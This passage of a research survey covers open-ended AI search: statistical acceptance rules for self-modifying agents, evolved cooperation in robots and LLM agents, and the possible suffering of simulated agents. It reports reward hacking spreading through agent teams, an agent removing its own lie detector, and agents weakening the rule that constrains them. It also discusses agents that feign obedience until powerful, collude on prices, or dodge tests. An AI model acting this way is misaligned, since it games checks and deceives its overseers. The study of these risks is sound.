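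This is a mesa-optimiser in a narrow sense. It adjusts an inner model to reduce an error, but does not plan or choose actions. The goal the researchers recovered, predicting the sequence well, was practically the same as what training rewarded. The result shows that training can produce an optimiser nobody wrote, but not that its goal is likely to differ from the selection criterion.

### Why Ecoffet and colleagues want automatic interpretability

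In most of these cases, researchers recognised something they already knew, such as momentum, gradient descent or the best way to predict a coin. An open-ended search that worked as its designers hope would produce algorithms unlike any in a textbook. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the usual ways of studying a network, such as finding which inputs activate a given neuron, need a lot of manual work and are designed for particular architectures, which a search might abandon. Neuroscientists have spent many decades trying to reverse-engineer one evolved learning system, the human brain, and have not finished. If a search produced even moderately complex new designs, people could not analyse them as fast as they appeared.

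They therefore call for methods that explain new architectures automatically, but admit that "interpretability" is too vague a goal to turn easily into a problem that a machine could learn to solve. One way to make it more precise would be to judge an explanation by whether people can use it to predict what the algorithm will do in a case that nobody has run yet. The analysis of DQNReg meets that standard, but a convincing account of why Lion works might not.

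### From proof to testing

A proof would remove the need for anyone to understand the algorithm. The machine described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) changes its own program only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected reward than leaving the program as it is. This applies even to changes to the part that looks for proofs. Leaving the program as it is includes the option of finding a better change later, so the machine never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

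The proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the environment and the rewards, so it is only as reliable as those axioms. The machine must also ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss a few good changes even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either, but people often adopt improvements based on experiments.

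Zhang and colleagues gave up on proof in the Darwin Gödel Machine because it was impractical. A tool for running tests may or may not help a coding agent, depending on the task and the language model inside the agent, and a tool designed for one setup can confuse the agent in another. Better theorem provers would not solve this by themselves, because nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will react to a new tool. Even a perfect proof would only cover the reward that people wrote down, so it would not protect them if they wrote down the wrong one.

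### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose that an agent passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean tests, people can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million clean tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, had no errors in 2,000 simulated runs and still gave an upper limit of about 0.19%. (The simple formula gives 0.15%, because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side rather than 2.5%.)

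A clean test record is weaker evidence when a search chose the algorithm, because the search tests many candidates and keeps the ones that pass. If 1,000 candidates all fail 1% of the time, each has a $0.99^{300} = 4.9\%$ chance of passing 300 tests without a failure, so about 49 of them will.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on one agent's failure rate | How many of the 1,000 would pass |
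|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 366 |
| 300 | 1% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.04 |

All 49 would have a perfect record, but none would be safer than the 951 that the search threw away. Only two or three of them would pass 300 *new* tests. Repeating the original tests could be useless, because an agent that gives the same answers will pass them every time. Experimenters can therefore handle a large number of candidates with fairly little extra testing, provided they keep some tests that the search has never used.

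### Deciding which changes to keep

A self-modifying agent faces the same problem at every step. Many systems accept a change whenever the new version scores higher on a small, fixed set of problems. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whatever looks significant. *SAGE* (2026) notes that repeated search favours changes that scored high by luck.

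ZayxShawn tested small language models that rewrote their own instructions, using 40 problems to judge each change and 120 others to check those decisions. When no substantial improvement was available, the agents still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them did not help. The most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

The proposed alternative tests each change with an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets only on problems that just one of the two versions gets right. Each time, the gambler bets half of the money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, these bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is no more than 1 in 20. The system accepts the change only if the gambler reaches $20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss. In the experiments,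 this rule accepted almost no useless changes and kept a real improvement that the researcher had hidden among them.

The guarantee covers each decision separately. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes, the rule could still accept five of them on average. Wu and colleagues want a limit on the chance of *any* mistake during an agent's whole life, so they divide a total error budget $\Delta$ among all its attempts. Attempt number $k$ gets

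$$\alpha_k = \frac{\Delta}{k(k+1)}$$

and these shares never add up to more than $\Delta$, however long the agent runs. With a total of 5%, the first attempt may use 2.5% but the tenth only 0.045%. This makes later improvements much harder to accept. In one calculation, the chance of recognising a small but real improvement with up to 512 observations fell from 29% at the usual 5% level to 5% at the tenth attempt.

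The extra evaluations that a lifetime budget requires are sometimes hard to justify. In a numerical experiment, accepting changes after a quick check led to at least one mistake in 76.5% of runs, while the lifetime budget led to none. But the lifetime budget used about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%. An ordinary 5% test at each step did just as well with fewer evaluations.

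In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) take an intermediate approach, limiting the expected *proportion* of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse. Across six combinations of model and task, 45.59% of the changes that a simple higher-score rule accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.78% under their own rule. Two stricter rules with lifetime limits were safe mainly because they accepted almost no changes, only three between them in 1,800 rounds.

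These mistakes did less damage than their number suggests. The average final gain was 23.6 points with the simple rule and 24.8 with the new one, and the simple rule came out ahead in two of the six cases. Gao and colleagues' guarantee also permits losses of less than 10 points. Ten accepted changes that each lost 2 points would each satisfy it but leave the agent 20 points worse. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers who study updates to medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

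All of these rules check whether a score has really improved, not whether the agent is safe. The coding agent that removed its own lie detector would have passed them easily, because its score really did go up. Experimenters could apply the same statistics to a safety test, but they would still need one that the agent could not game.

### Limits on endless improvement

An agent that changes its own design can also become so flexible that a good score on its data is little evidence that it has found a real pattern. Suppose it sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ can sort any $d+1$ points in every possible way. If the agent has 20 examples and keeps raising the degree whenever that improves its score, it can get all 20 right even if coin tosses decided the groups.

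Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a general version of this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They consider every predictor that an agent could reach by modifying itself, and measure the flexibility of the whole collection by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Learning from enough examples is guaranteed for any data if and only if that number has an upper limit. This guarantee covers even the worst possible data. Large neural networks often do well on real data without meeting such conditions, so an agent that breaks the limit could still learn well in practice, though without the guarantee.

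Their remedy has two parts. A change must improve the score on separate validation data by a clear margin, and it must keep the agent within a fixed limit on flexibility. If each accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least $\tau$, the number of changes cannot exceed

$$\frac{R_0 - R^*}{\tau}$$

where $R_0$ is the error rate at the start and $R^*$ the lowest one possible within the limit. An agent that starts at 30%, could at best reach 10%, and has to improve by 2 points each time can change itself at most ten times. Wu and colleagues reach a related conclusion: with a fixed lifetime budget and a limit on how strong the evidence from any one attempt can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite.

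This limit is awkward for open-ended search, which is meant to continue indefinitely. A search can avoid it by inventing new tasks, as POET does, but a certificate for the old tasks does not cover the new ones.

The agent also must not be able to edit the rule for accepting changes. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, its data and the error budget in a protected layer, so their system cannot rewrite everything. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent under pressure to improve may have reason to weaken the rule that constrains it. If the agent can edit the rule, something else has to check those edits, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system changes how it improves itself, earlier checks may no longer be valid. This warning already applies to hyperagents, whose meta agents rewrite themselves.

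### A learner that keeps changing after the test

A test measures an inner learner in one state, $\theta_T$, but its later experiences move it to states that the test did not include, even if nobody rewrites its code. This violates an assumption behind all the arithmetic so far, which is that the agent people test is the one they will use.

Suppose a learner's chance of failing on its $t$-th task is $t/100{,}000$, perhaps because it slowly picks up bad habits. It has about a 64% chance of completing its first 300 tasks without a failure. If it does, people would conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time, but by its 10,000th task it would be failing one time in ten. Testing 300 fresh copies on one task each would be even less informative, since none of them would have had time to change. A change can also be sudden, as with the customer service agent whose safety collapsed soon after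 a single refund.

One answer is to count a whole life as a single test. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish certifying a trained model, which requires new examples, from certifying the procedure that trained it, which requires complete new training runs. For an inner learner, 300 complete lives without a disaster would suggest that fewer than 1% of lives contain one. But each life would have to be as long and as varied as the learner's real period of use. That may be possible for a walking robot in a simulator, but hardly for a general AI that people expect to use for years. Developers could instead stop the learning before release, which gives up much of the reason for building a learner, or repeat the tests regularly while it is in use.

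Understanding a learning rule can provide guarantees that tests cannot. If Lion's weight-shrinking term is switched off, no step can move any weight by more than $\eta$, because the sign is always −1, 0 or 1. With $\eta = 0.0001$, no weight can move by more than 0.1 in 1,000 steps, whatever data the network sees. No number of tests could establish this, but anyone can read it off the formula. The guarantee is modest, because many small changes to a network's weights can add up to a large change in its behaviour. Nobody can yet read off even this kind of limit for the rule that Oh and colleagues discovered, or for learning hidden in a network's activity.

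## Can a selection environment produce cooperative or ethical agents?

Even if people cannot read an agent's learning rule, they can choose the conditions under which a search selects agents by deciding which agents meet, how often they meet, and whose success counts. Clune warned that a world of brutal competition might breed violent or deceptive agents, so a different world might breed cooperative ones. An agent cooperates when it acts for mutual benefit even though it could gain more, at least for a while, by exploiting others. Ethical behaviour is more demanding because it includes treating others well when they have nothing to offer in return. Biologists know fairly precisely when selection favours cooperation, but they know much less about how to select for ethics.

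### When cooperation pays

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when $rb > c$, where $r$ is their relatedness, $b$ is the relative's reproductive gain and $c$ is the helper's reproductive loss.

Take a group of eight robots in which seven are copies of one another and the eighth is unrelated. Each of the seven has six copies among its seven companions, while the eighth has none, so the average relatedness is

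$$\frac{7 \times \tfrac{6}{7} + 0}{8} = 0.75$$

Suppose a robot that brings food home can keep it and earn 1 point, or share it and give the others 4 points in total. If relatedness is 0.75, a robot that shares gives up 1 point and on average passes $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ points to robots with the same genes, so genes for sharing spread. If relatedness were 0.25 and keeping the food earned 3 points, sharing would pass on only 1 point, so genes for keeping food would spread instead.

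Unrelated agents can also do well by cooperating if they expect to meet again. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting always earns a player more points than cooperating.

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance $w$ of another. A player using the strategy "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. Two such players always cooperate, so each expects $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = 3/(1-w)$ points. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worse if $w$ is more than one half. But a player who alternates, defecting first and then cooperating, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Tit for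 tat does at least as well as this only if

$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge \frac{5}{1-w^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

| Chance of another round | Tit for tat | Always defects | Alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

Each column shows a player's expected points against a partner who plays tit for tat. When the chance of another round is at least two thirds, so that games last at least three rounds on average, tit for tat is stable, meaning a lone newcomer with a different strategy cannot do better.

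A population in which everyone defects is stable too, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses a point to each defector in the first round and never gets it back. Cooperation can still start if cooperators tend to meet one another. With $w = 0.9$, a few tit-for-tat players among defectors will spread if as few as 5% of their games are with one another. An experimenter who controls the pairings can therefore strongly affect what evolves.

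### Foxes and hens

Animal breeders have changed temperament by deliberate selection. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farm foxes for tameness in Siberia. Experimenters tried to touch and feed each young fox by hand, and bred only from the few that reacted with the least fear and aggression. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that this took only about 30 generations, and take it as evidence that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But the foxes' ancestors had lived on fur farms for decades, so the experiment did not start with wild animals.

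The experimenters could score tameness directly in each fox. Peace within a group is harder to select for, because the individuals that do best may be the ones that harm the others. Suppose four gentle hens in one cage lay 200 eggs each, while in another cage a bully lays 250 and its three victims lay 50 each. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layer will choose the bully, but one who breeds from the best cage will choose the gentle hens, because they laid 800 eggs and the other cage only 400.

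In the 1980s the geneticist William Muir housed hens in family groups and selected whole cages, keeping or rejecting each family together. Between the second and fourth generations, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% to about 9%, roughly the rate for unselected hens that lived alone. The number of eggs per hen more than doubled. Hamilton's rule also helps to explain the result, because the cage-mates were sisters or half-sisters, and a hen that spared them was sparing relatives that shared many of its genes.

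Both experiments succeeded because the breeders measured something very close to what they wanted. Neither shows how the animals would treat anyone who was not part of the selection. For example, Muir's procedure did not favour hens that were gentle with strangers.

### Robots that share food and robots that hide it

Robot experiments let researchers change the rules one at a time. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an experiment in which groups of ten small robots pushed tokens to a wall. A large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for each of the ten, while a small one needed one robot and earned a point only for that robot. Cooperation evolved in all 20 runs when there were only large tokens, but when there were both kinds, groups of unrelated robots specialised in the small ones. Pushing a large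 token earned the group ten points, but each robot pushing it got only one, which it could earn more easily by itself. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) reports that related robots evolved to push the large tokens together.

The case of the eight food-sharing robots comes from *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011), which simulated 200 such groups at a time and tested 25 combinations of relatedness ($r$) and cost-to-benefit ratio ($c/b$), with 20 separate populations for each. After 500 generations, altruism had evolved wherever $r$ was greater than $c/b$, and selfishness had taken over wherever $r$ was smaller. When the two were equal, selection favored neither, and the amount of sharing drifted differently in different populations.

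The original rule assumes that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently, but neither was true of these robots. In two of the 25 treatments, the researchers altered one gene in each of thousands of robots, and more than 40% of the mutations changed a robot's performance by over a quarter. The rule's predictions were still correct, which is good evidence that experimenters can set the level of altruism in a simple world by choosing $r$, $b$ and $c$.

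This would be much harder in a rich world, where nobody sets the costs and benefits and researchers have to estimate them. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, needed data from a long-term study of wild birds to show that helping to feed others' chicks lowers a bird's own chance of survival. The robots' altruism was also very simple, since a single output of a network with 33 connections determined whether a robot shared.

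Selection can also work against sharing. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots in groups of ten earned a point for each moment they spent near food and lost one for each moment near poison. They could also flash a blue light that the others could see. At first they flashed at random, but as they got better at finding food they gathered around it, so most of the light came from there. Robots then evolved to follow the light, and the food became crowded, since only eight could feed at once.

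The best 20% of individual robots became the parents of each new generation, so a robot that attracted rivals to its food was less likely to have offspring. Robots soon evolved to flash their lights less, especially near food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never flashed there. The score did not depend on light, and the robots did not know they were hiding anything. Yet *After 150 years of watching* reports that deceptive strategies also emerged in related experiments.

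The experimenters could probably have prevented this by making room at the food for all ten robots or by selecting whole groups. But they could not have relied on selection to remove a harmful behaviour completely. As the light near food became less informative, robots responded to it less, so flashing did a robot less harm and selection against flashing weakened. At the end, 11.2% of robots still flashed more than half the time near food. A search that penalises a harmful trait only when it does damage may likewise fail to eliminate the trait once the damage is rare.

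In the first phase of *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, the robots could not play tit for tat because they had no memory of earlier meetings. High rates of helping still evolved when each robot's partner was a copy of itself. Robots with unrelated partners evolved to avoid helping, so they helped less often than they would have by chance.

### Evolving the motives of agents that learn

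The robots' genes fixed their behaviour, but an open-ended search might instead shape what an inner learner finds rewarding. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, with agents that learned to play two video games in groups of five. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, which stop growing if the water supply gets too dirty. Someone has to leave the orchard to clean the water, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that pick quickly do well at first but ruin the orchard for everyone.

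Each agent learned from its own reward plus an extra one that depended on how all five players were doing:

$$R_i = x_i + u_\varphi(e_1, \dots, e_5)$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s reward from the game, and $e_j$ is a running total of player $j$'s rewards that gives more weight to recent ones. The outer search sets $u_\varphi$, a tiny neural network that works like an inherited social motive. It could make an agent enjoy others' success, resent it or ignore it. The results depended on how the search scored this motive and on which agents played together.

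| Motive | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | No reward in Cleanup and early ruin in Harvest |
| Scored by the agent's own earnings | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators play with cooperators | Same as with random partners |
| Scored by the agent's own earnings | Cooperators play with cooperators | Very good |
| Shared by all five players and scored by the group's earnings | Random | Very good |

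When agents had random partners and were scored individually, they mostly evolved selfish motives, because a generous motive led an agent to help its competitors. Matching cooperators with one another solved this, but the experimenters had to identify which agents were cooperating. In Cleanup, they did so by counting how often each agent cleaned.

The shared motive worked without that matching. The search kept separate populations of agents and motives. It still scored each agent by what it earned individually, but scored each motive by the total earnings of the five players who had it. In Cleanup, the best motives came close to rewarding agents whenever others were rewarded. Harvest seems to have needed a more complicated motive, perhaps because agents there also had to stop one another from taking too many apples.

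This is the most encouraging of these experiments for open-ended meta-learning, because it has both an outer search and an inner learner, and the search produced something like concern for others. But the agents could see one another's exact earnings. Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise, or even deception, to this information in future work. The score also covered only the five players, so the search did not select for concern for anyone else.

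### Advice that passes between generations

Language-model agents can pass on strategies as text, without changes to their weights. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve copies of one model played a game in which a donor gives some of its money to a partner, who receives twice the amount. Agents never met the same partner again, but they could see how generous a partner had been in the previous round, so generosity could earn a good reputation. After twelve rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations.

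In a simple model of such games, it is worth helping only those who have helped others if

$$qb > c$$

where $q$ is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Since gifts double in value here, $q$ has to be more than one half. But as Vallinder and Hughes explain, agents that help everyone do just as well while nobody cheats. If they take over, nobody is left to punish the next cheat.

Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became cooperative in three of five runs, while donations by GPT-4o declined in all five. In the first generation, the three Claude societies that became cooperative gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their money, and the other two gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society ends up in mutual defection if its initial donations fall below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the idea fits the repeated game, in which cooperation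 and defection can both be stable.

The effect of allowing punishment also depended on the model. When agents could pay to reduce a partner's wealth, the Claude societies generally grew richer. The Gemini 1.5 Flash societies punished partners in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result suggests that a rule that supports cooperation among one kind of agent may not work for another.

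### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents that learn from one another can also pick up bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Each problem's tests included a faulty one that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. In the main experiments, only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

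In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied a good deal between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. The agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record listed as accepted.

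Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over four rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

These experiments involved no reproduction, and the models' weights never changed. The habit of cheating also largely faded outside the conversation in which it began. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they mainly show how cheating spreads once it has started.

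The shared record is worrying in open-ended search because, in a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a cheat that passes the tests could spread through the archive to many descendants. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A search could likewise require an agent to pass hidden tests before it can have offspring.

### Selecting for obedience

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes shaping the social structure of the training world so that it rewards agents for obedience. In his central example, a planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. A worker gets the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions, only the planner's short commands. The planner's task changes partway through, so the worker has to keep listening. Each worker also serves many planners, so that it does not learn to obey just one.

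Task variety makes it harder for a worker to succeed while ignoring its planner. A worker that always does the same task will be right half the time if there are two equally common tasks, but only once in 100 if there are 100. But some habits, such as gathering resources, are useful for almost any task, and a worker could come to value resources for their own sake while still obeying the planner. Ngo therefore wants the search to generate worlds in which pursuing each such goal does worse than following the planner. Like the minimax-regret methods for the coin game, this works only if the search can find such worlds.

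Ngo also suggests other conditions that would make obedience more useful to agents. Workers that see much less of the world than their planners have more reason to trust commands. Agents that must learn most of what they know from others have more reason to listen, and tasks that need large-scale coordination give everyone a reason to follow a central plan. These conditions would also teach agents to obey whoever gives the orders, so the results would be only as ethical as the planner.

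Ngo presents these ideas as speculative and raises a serious problem with them. Agents that learn to obey other artificial agents might not obey people, who are very different. Including people in the training would help, but it would probably be too expensive to do for more than a small part of it.

### Steering a search without knowing where it will go

Researchers could apply the copying experiment proposed by Ecoffet and colleagues to the donor game. They would copy a society of Claude agents after its first generation and let the copies continue separately. If societies that start out generous nearly always end up cooperative, researchers could discard the others early. But if copies of the same society often end up different, they could predict little from early behaviour.

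Wang and colleagues had already tried something like the proposed controller for choosing a selection criterion, on a small scale. Their outer search found a reward for each agent that led to high total earnings for the group, which was the intended goal. This worked because the earnings came from apples, which are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether an agent is ethical.

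Another proposal, by Ecoffet and colleagues, is a benchmark for searches that must never create certain solutions, even once. Ordinary selection discards a dangerous agent only after creating and testing it, which is too late if the test itself does harm. In the benchmark, the search keeps an archive with many niches, each for a different kind of solution. Researchers would give it one list of niches to fill and another in which it must never find a high-scoring solution. The search could avoid the forbidden niches by choosing which solutions to use as parents, perhaps based on what it knows about which niches are similar. In a simpler version, a robot has to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

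The search has to predict which variants are dangerous before testing any of them. It could avoid everything that remotely resembles a forbidden niche, but it would then miss many useful discoveries. The benchmark would at least measure how much a given level of caution reduces creativity. For cooperation, the forbidden list might include skill at deceiving partners, but a skilled negotiator and a skilled liar may be close neighbours in such an archive.

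### Who would benefit, and for how long?

An agent may be kind only to partners that are useful to it. Suppose an agent cooperates with people because it expects to need them again, with a 90% chance of another round. Cooperation is then worth $3/0.1 = 30$ points to it, and constant defection only 14. If the agent becomes able to do without people and the chance drops to 10%, cooperation is worth 3.3 points and defection 5.1. An agent that calculates its interests would switch to defecting, although its goal had stayed the same.

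An agent with a real liking for others would not have this problem. People often tip waiters they will never see again, although selection presumably favoured generosity because it tended to benefit the generous person. The motive that evolved in Cleanup was more reliable in this way, because the agent found others' success rewarding whether or not they could help it in return. This is a reason to select for motives instead of leaving agents to work out when cooperation benefits them. Doing so would not help if later selection gradually removed the motive, as selection on individual scores probably would.

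Agents may also favour their own group. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping an exact copy (relatedness $r = 1$) whenever the copy gains more than the helper loses. An agent's relatedness to an unrelated human is 0, so the rule never favours a sacrifice for that human. Waibel and colleagues' robots shared with everyone in the group only because they could not tell relatives from strangers. Agents can also favour a group that is not defined by genes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that reduce their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share information.

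AI agents that cooperate well with one another could therefore be more dangerous to people than agents that do not. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that represent different companies and collude to fix prices. They leave open how to produce agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude against it. One partial answer is to include people's interests in the group's score, as each hen's cage-mates were included in the cage's score. But most of a long search would have to use simulated people instead of real ones, and the agents might learn to care only about the simulated people.

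The hardest problem is an agent that cooperates only while people are testing it. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo considers an agent that learned to value resources during a long search and then receives a little further training to run a company responsibly. It might give up its old goal, or it might realise that it can get more resources by pretending to be obedient until it has more power. In both cases, people would see a good chief executive. Belyaev's foxes could not have planned such a deception, so their behaviour towards a human hand was good evidence of their temperament. Behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence about an agent that understands the test's purpose.

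Ngo would test agents in unfamiliar simulated worlds with AIs they have never met, then on increasingly complex tasks in the real world. Researchers could also pair an agent with partners that cannot repay help or punish harm, to see whether it is kind only when kindness benefits it. If some partners were people and others were copies of the agent, the same test would show whether the agent favours one group. But an agent that could recognise these tests might get around them, as the programs in Avida did.

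## Could evolved simulated agents suffer, and what would follow?

Many of Muir's hens died before selection produced peaceful ones. If simulated agents can suffer, breeding good ones may involve similar harm. Animals suffered enormously while human intelligence evolved, and Clune asked in his 2019 paper whether it would be ethical to run an algorithm that repeats this, even if the suffering helped to produce AI. He also asked whether society should ban such algorithms and pursue ones that involve no suffering. He left these questions open, and wrote that even raising them was a risk to his career.

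An agent can suffer only if it is sentient, meaning it can have feelings such as pain and pleasure. POET's walkers are unlikely to be sentient because their networks are so small and simple. The concern is mainly about agents that a more ambitious search might create.

### From failed variants to suffering

A search has to produce many variants that fail, because the ones that work can't be identified in advance. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues write in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that selection favours successful forms "at the cost of large numbers of failures". POET tests 512 altered versions of each walker in every round, so with 20 courses it runs more than 10,000 trials a round.

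Pain might also be useful to agents that learn. An animal hurt by touching something hot will avoid it next time. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, notes that the brain's dopamine system seems to use a form of temporal-difference learning, the method that Co-Reyes and colleagues' search rediscovered. Evolution produced pain while selecting for survival, and a search that selects for good learners might produce something similar. The search that Wang and colleagues ran on Cleanup already shaped its learners' rewards.

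Some of these agents might be sentient. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that consciousness depends on the right kind of computation, and that silicon could carry it out as well as neurons. Clune thinks a simulation of a human brain and body down to each subatomic particle would probably feel what the real person feels. Bostrom and Shulman add that two beings with the same abilities and experiences matter equally, however they came into existence. So if an evolved agent can feel pain, its developers can't excuse its suffering by saying they didn't design it to feel pain.

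Finally, computers could run such agents in huge numbers. Bostrom and Shulman think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience, and that running it twice as fast fits the same experience into half the time. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, warns that advanced AI could lead to far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, for example by running simulations that contain sentient beings. It adds that advanced AI might also prevent suffering on that scale.

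Some of this suffering could be hidden inside an AI. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of conscious beings that an AI creates within its own mind. A capable agent might run a search of its own, or model other minds in so much detail that the models became sentient. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think regulators may have to monitor an AI's private thoughts.

Eiben and colleagues give another reason for moral concern, which doesn't depend on feelings. Robots that reproduce and evolve might count as a form of life, and people might come to believe that the whole population deserves protection. They ask whether using a "kill switch" on such robots would be turning off a machine or killing a living being. But sentience is a much better reason to care about an agent than its ability to reproduce and evolve, since bacteria do both and few people feel guilty about killing them.

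### Does selection produce more suffering than enjoyment?

Evolved agents might also enjoy their lives. Tomasik doubts that most animals in a new ecosystem would, because predation, disease and early death would be common, and he asks whether creating such an ecosystem is acceptable. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model to try to settle whether animals generally enjoy their lives.

Ng assumed that feelings have a cost, such as energy, and that natural selection uses them economically. Suppose that an animal that reproduces gets enjoyment $E$ at a cost of $C_E$, that one that fails gets suffering $S$ at a cost of $C_S$, and that there are $n$ failures for every success. Selection makes the contrast between success and failure as strong as it can within a fixed budget, which requires

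$$n\,E'(C_E) = S'(C_S)$$

where $E'$ and $S'$ are the extra feeling that a little more cost would buy. When failure is common, it is expensive to make every failure hurt, so each one hurts less. Ng thought that this would not be enough to make up for the number of failures, and concluded that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature.

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in that last step. Suppose that both feelings grow as their cost raised to the power $\beta$, where $\beta$ is less than 1. The condition above then gives

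$$E = n^{\beta/(1-\beta)}\,S$$

and the result depends heavily on $\beta$. With 100 failures for every success, it works out as follows.

| $\beta$ | Suffering in one failure, if one success brings 1 unit of enjoyment | Total suffering for each unit of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Nobody has measured $\beta$ in any animal, so Groff and Ng conclude that the balance could go either way. With a logarithmic curve, which they consider more plausible, a larger budget for feeling shifts the balance towards suffering. If richer minds have larger budgets, a search that aims at general intelligence may therefore shift the balance towards suffering, but Groff and Ng are unsure how to interpret the budget. Groff stresses in *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019) that the new result does not show that enjoyment predominates.

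The correction is even less reassuring for simulated agents. A computer search involves no metabolism, so unless experimenters penalize agents for the computing they use, there may be little selection pressure to make common failures hurt less.

In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) doubts that this pressure has much effect even in nature. It might work for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little by protecting their legs. But most sea turtles die as babies, while the survivors live for decades and need pain to help them avoid danger. The capacity for pain does not appear only after the dangerous early period, so the babies that birds eat can presumably feel it too. Likewise, if a search discards most of its learners early, those learners may have the same capacity for pain as the ones it keeps.

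Hunger is another problem for the argument, since an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food. Selection also does little about arthritis, which mostly affects animals that have already reproduced. An outer search could likewise do little about suffering, because it scores a learner at the end of its run. Two learners with the same final score would rank equally, even if one had been miserable throughout.

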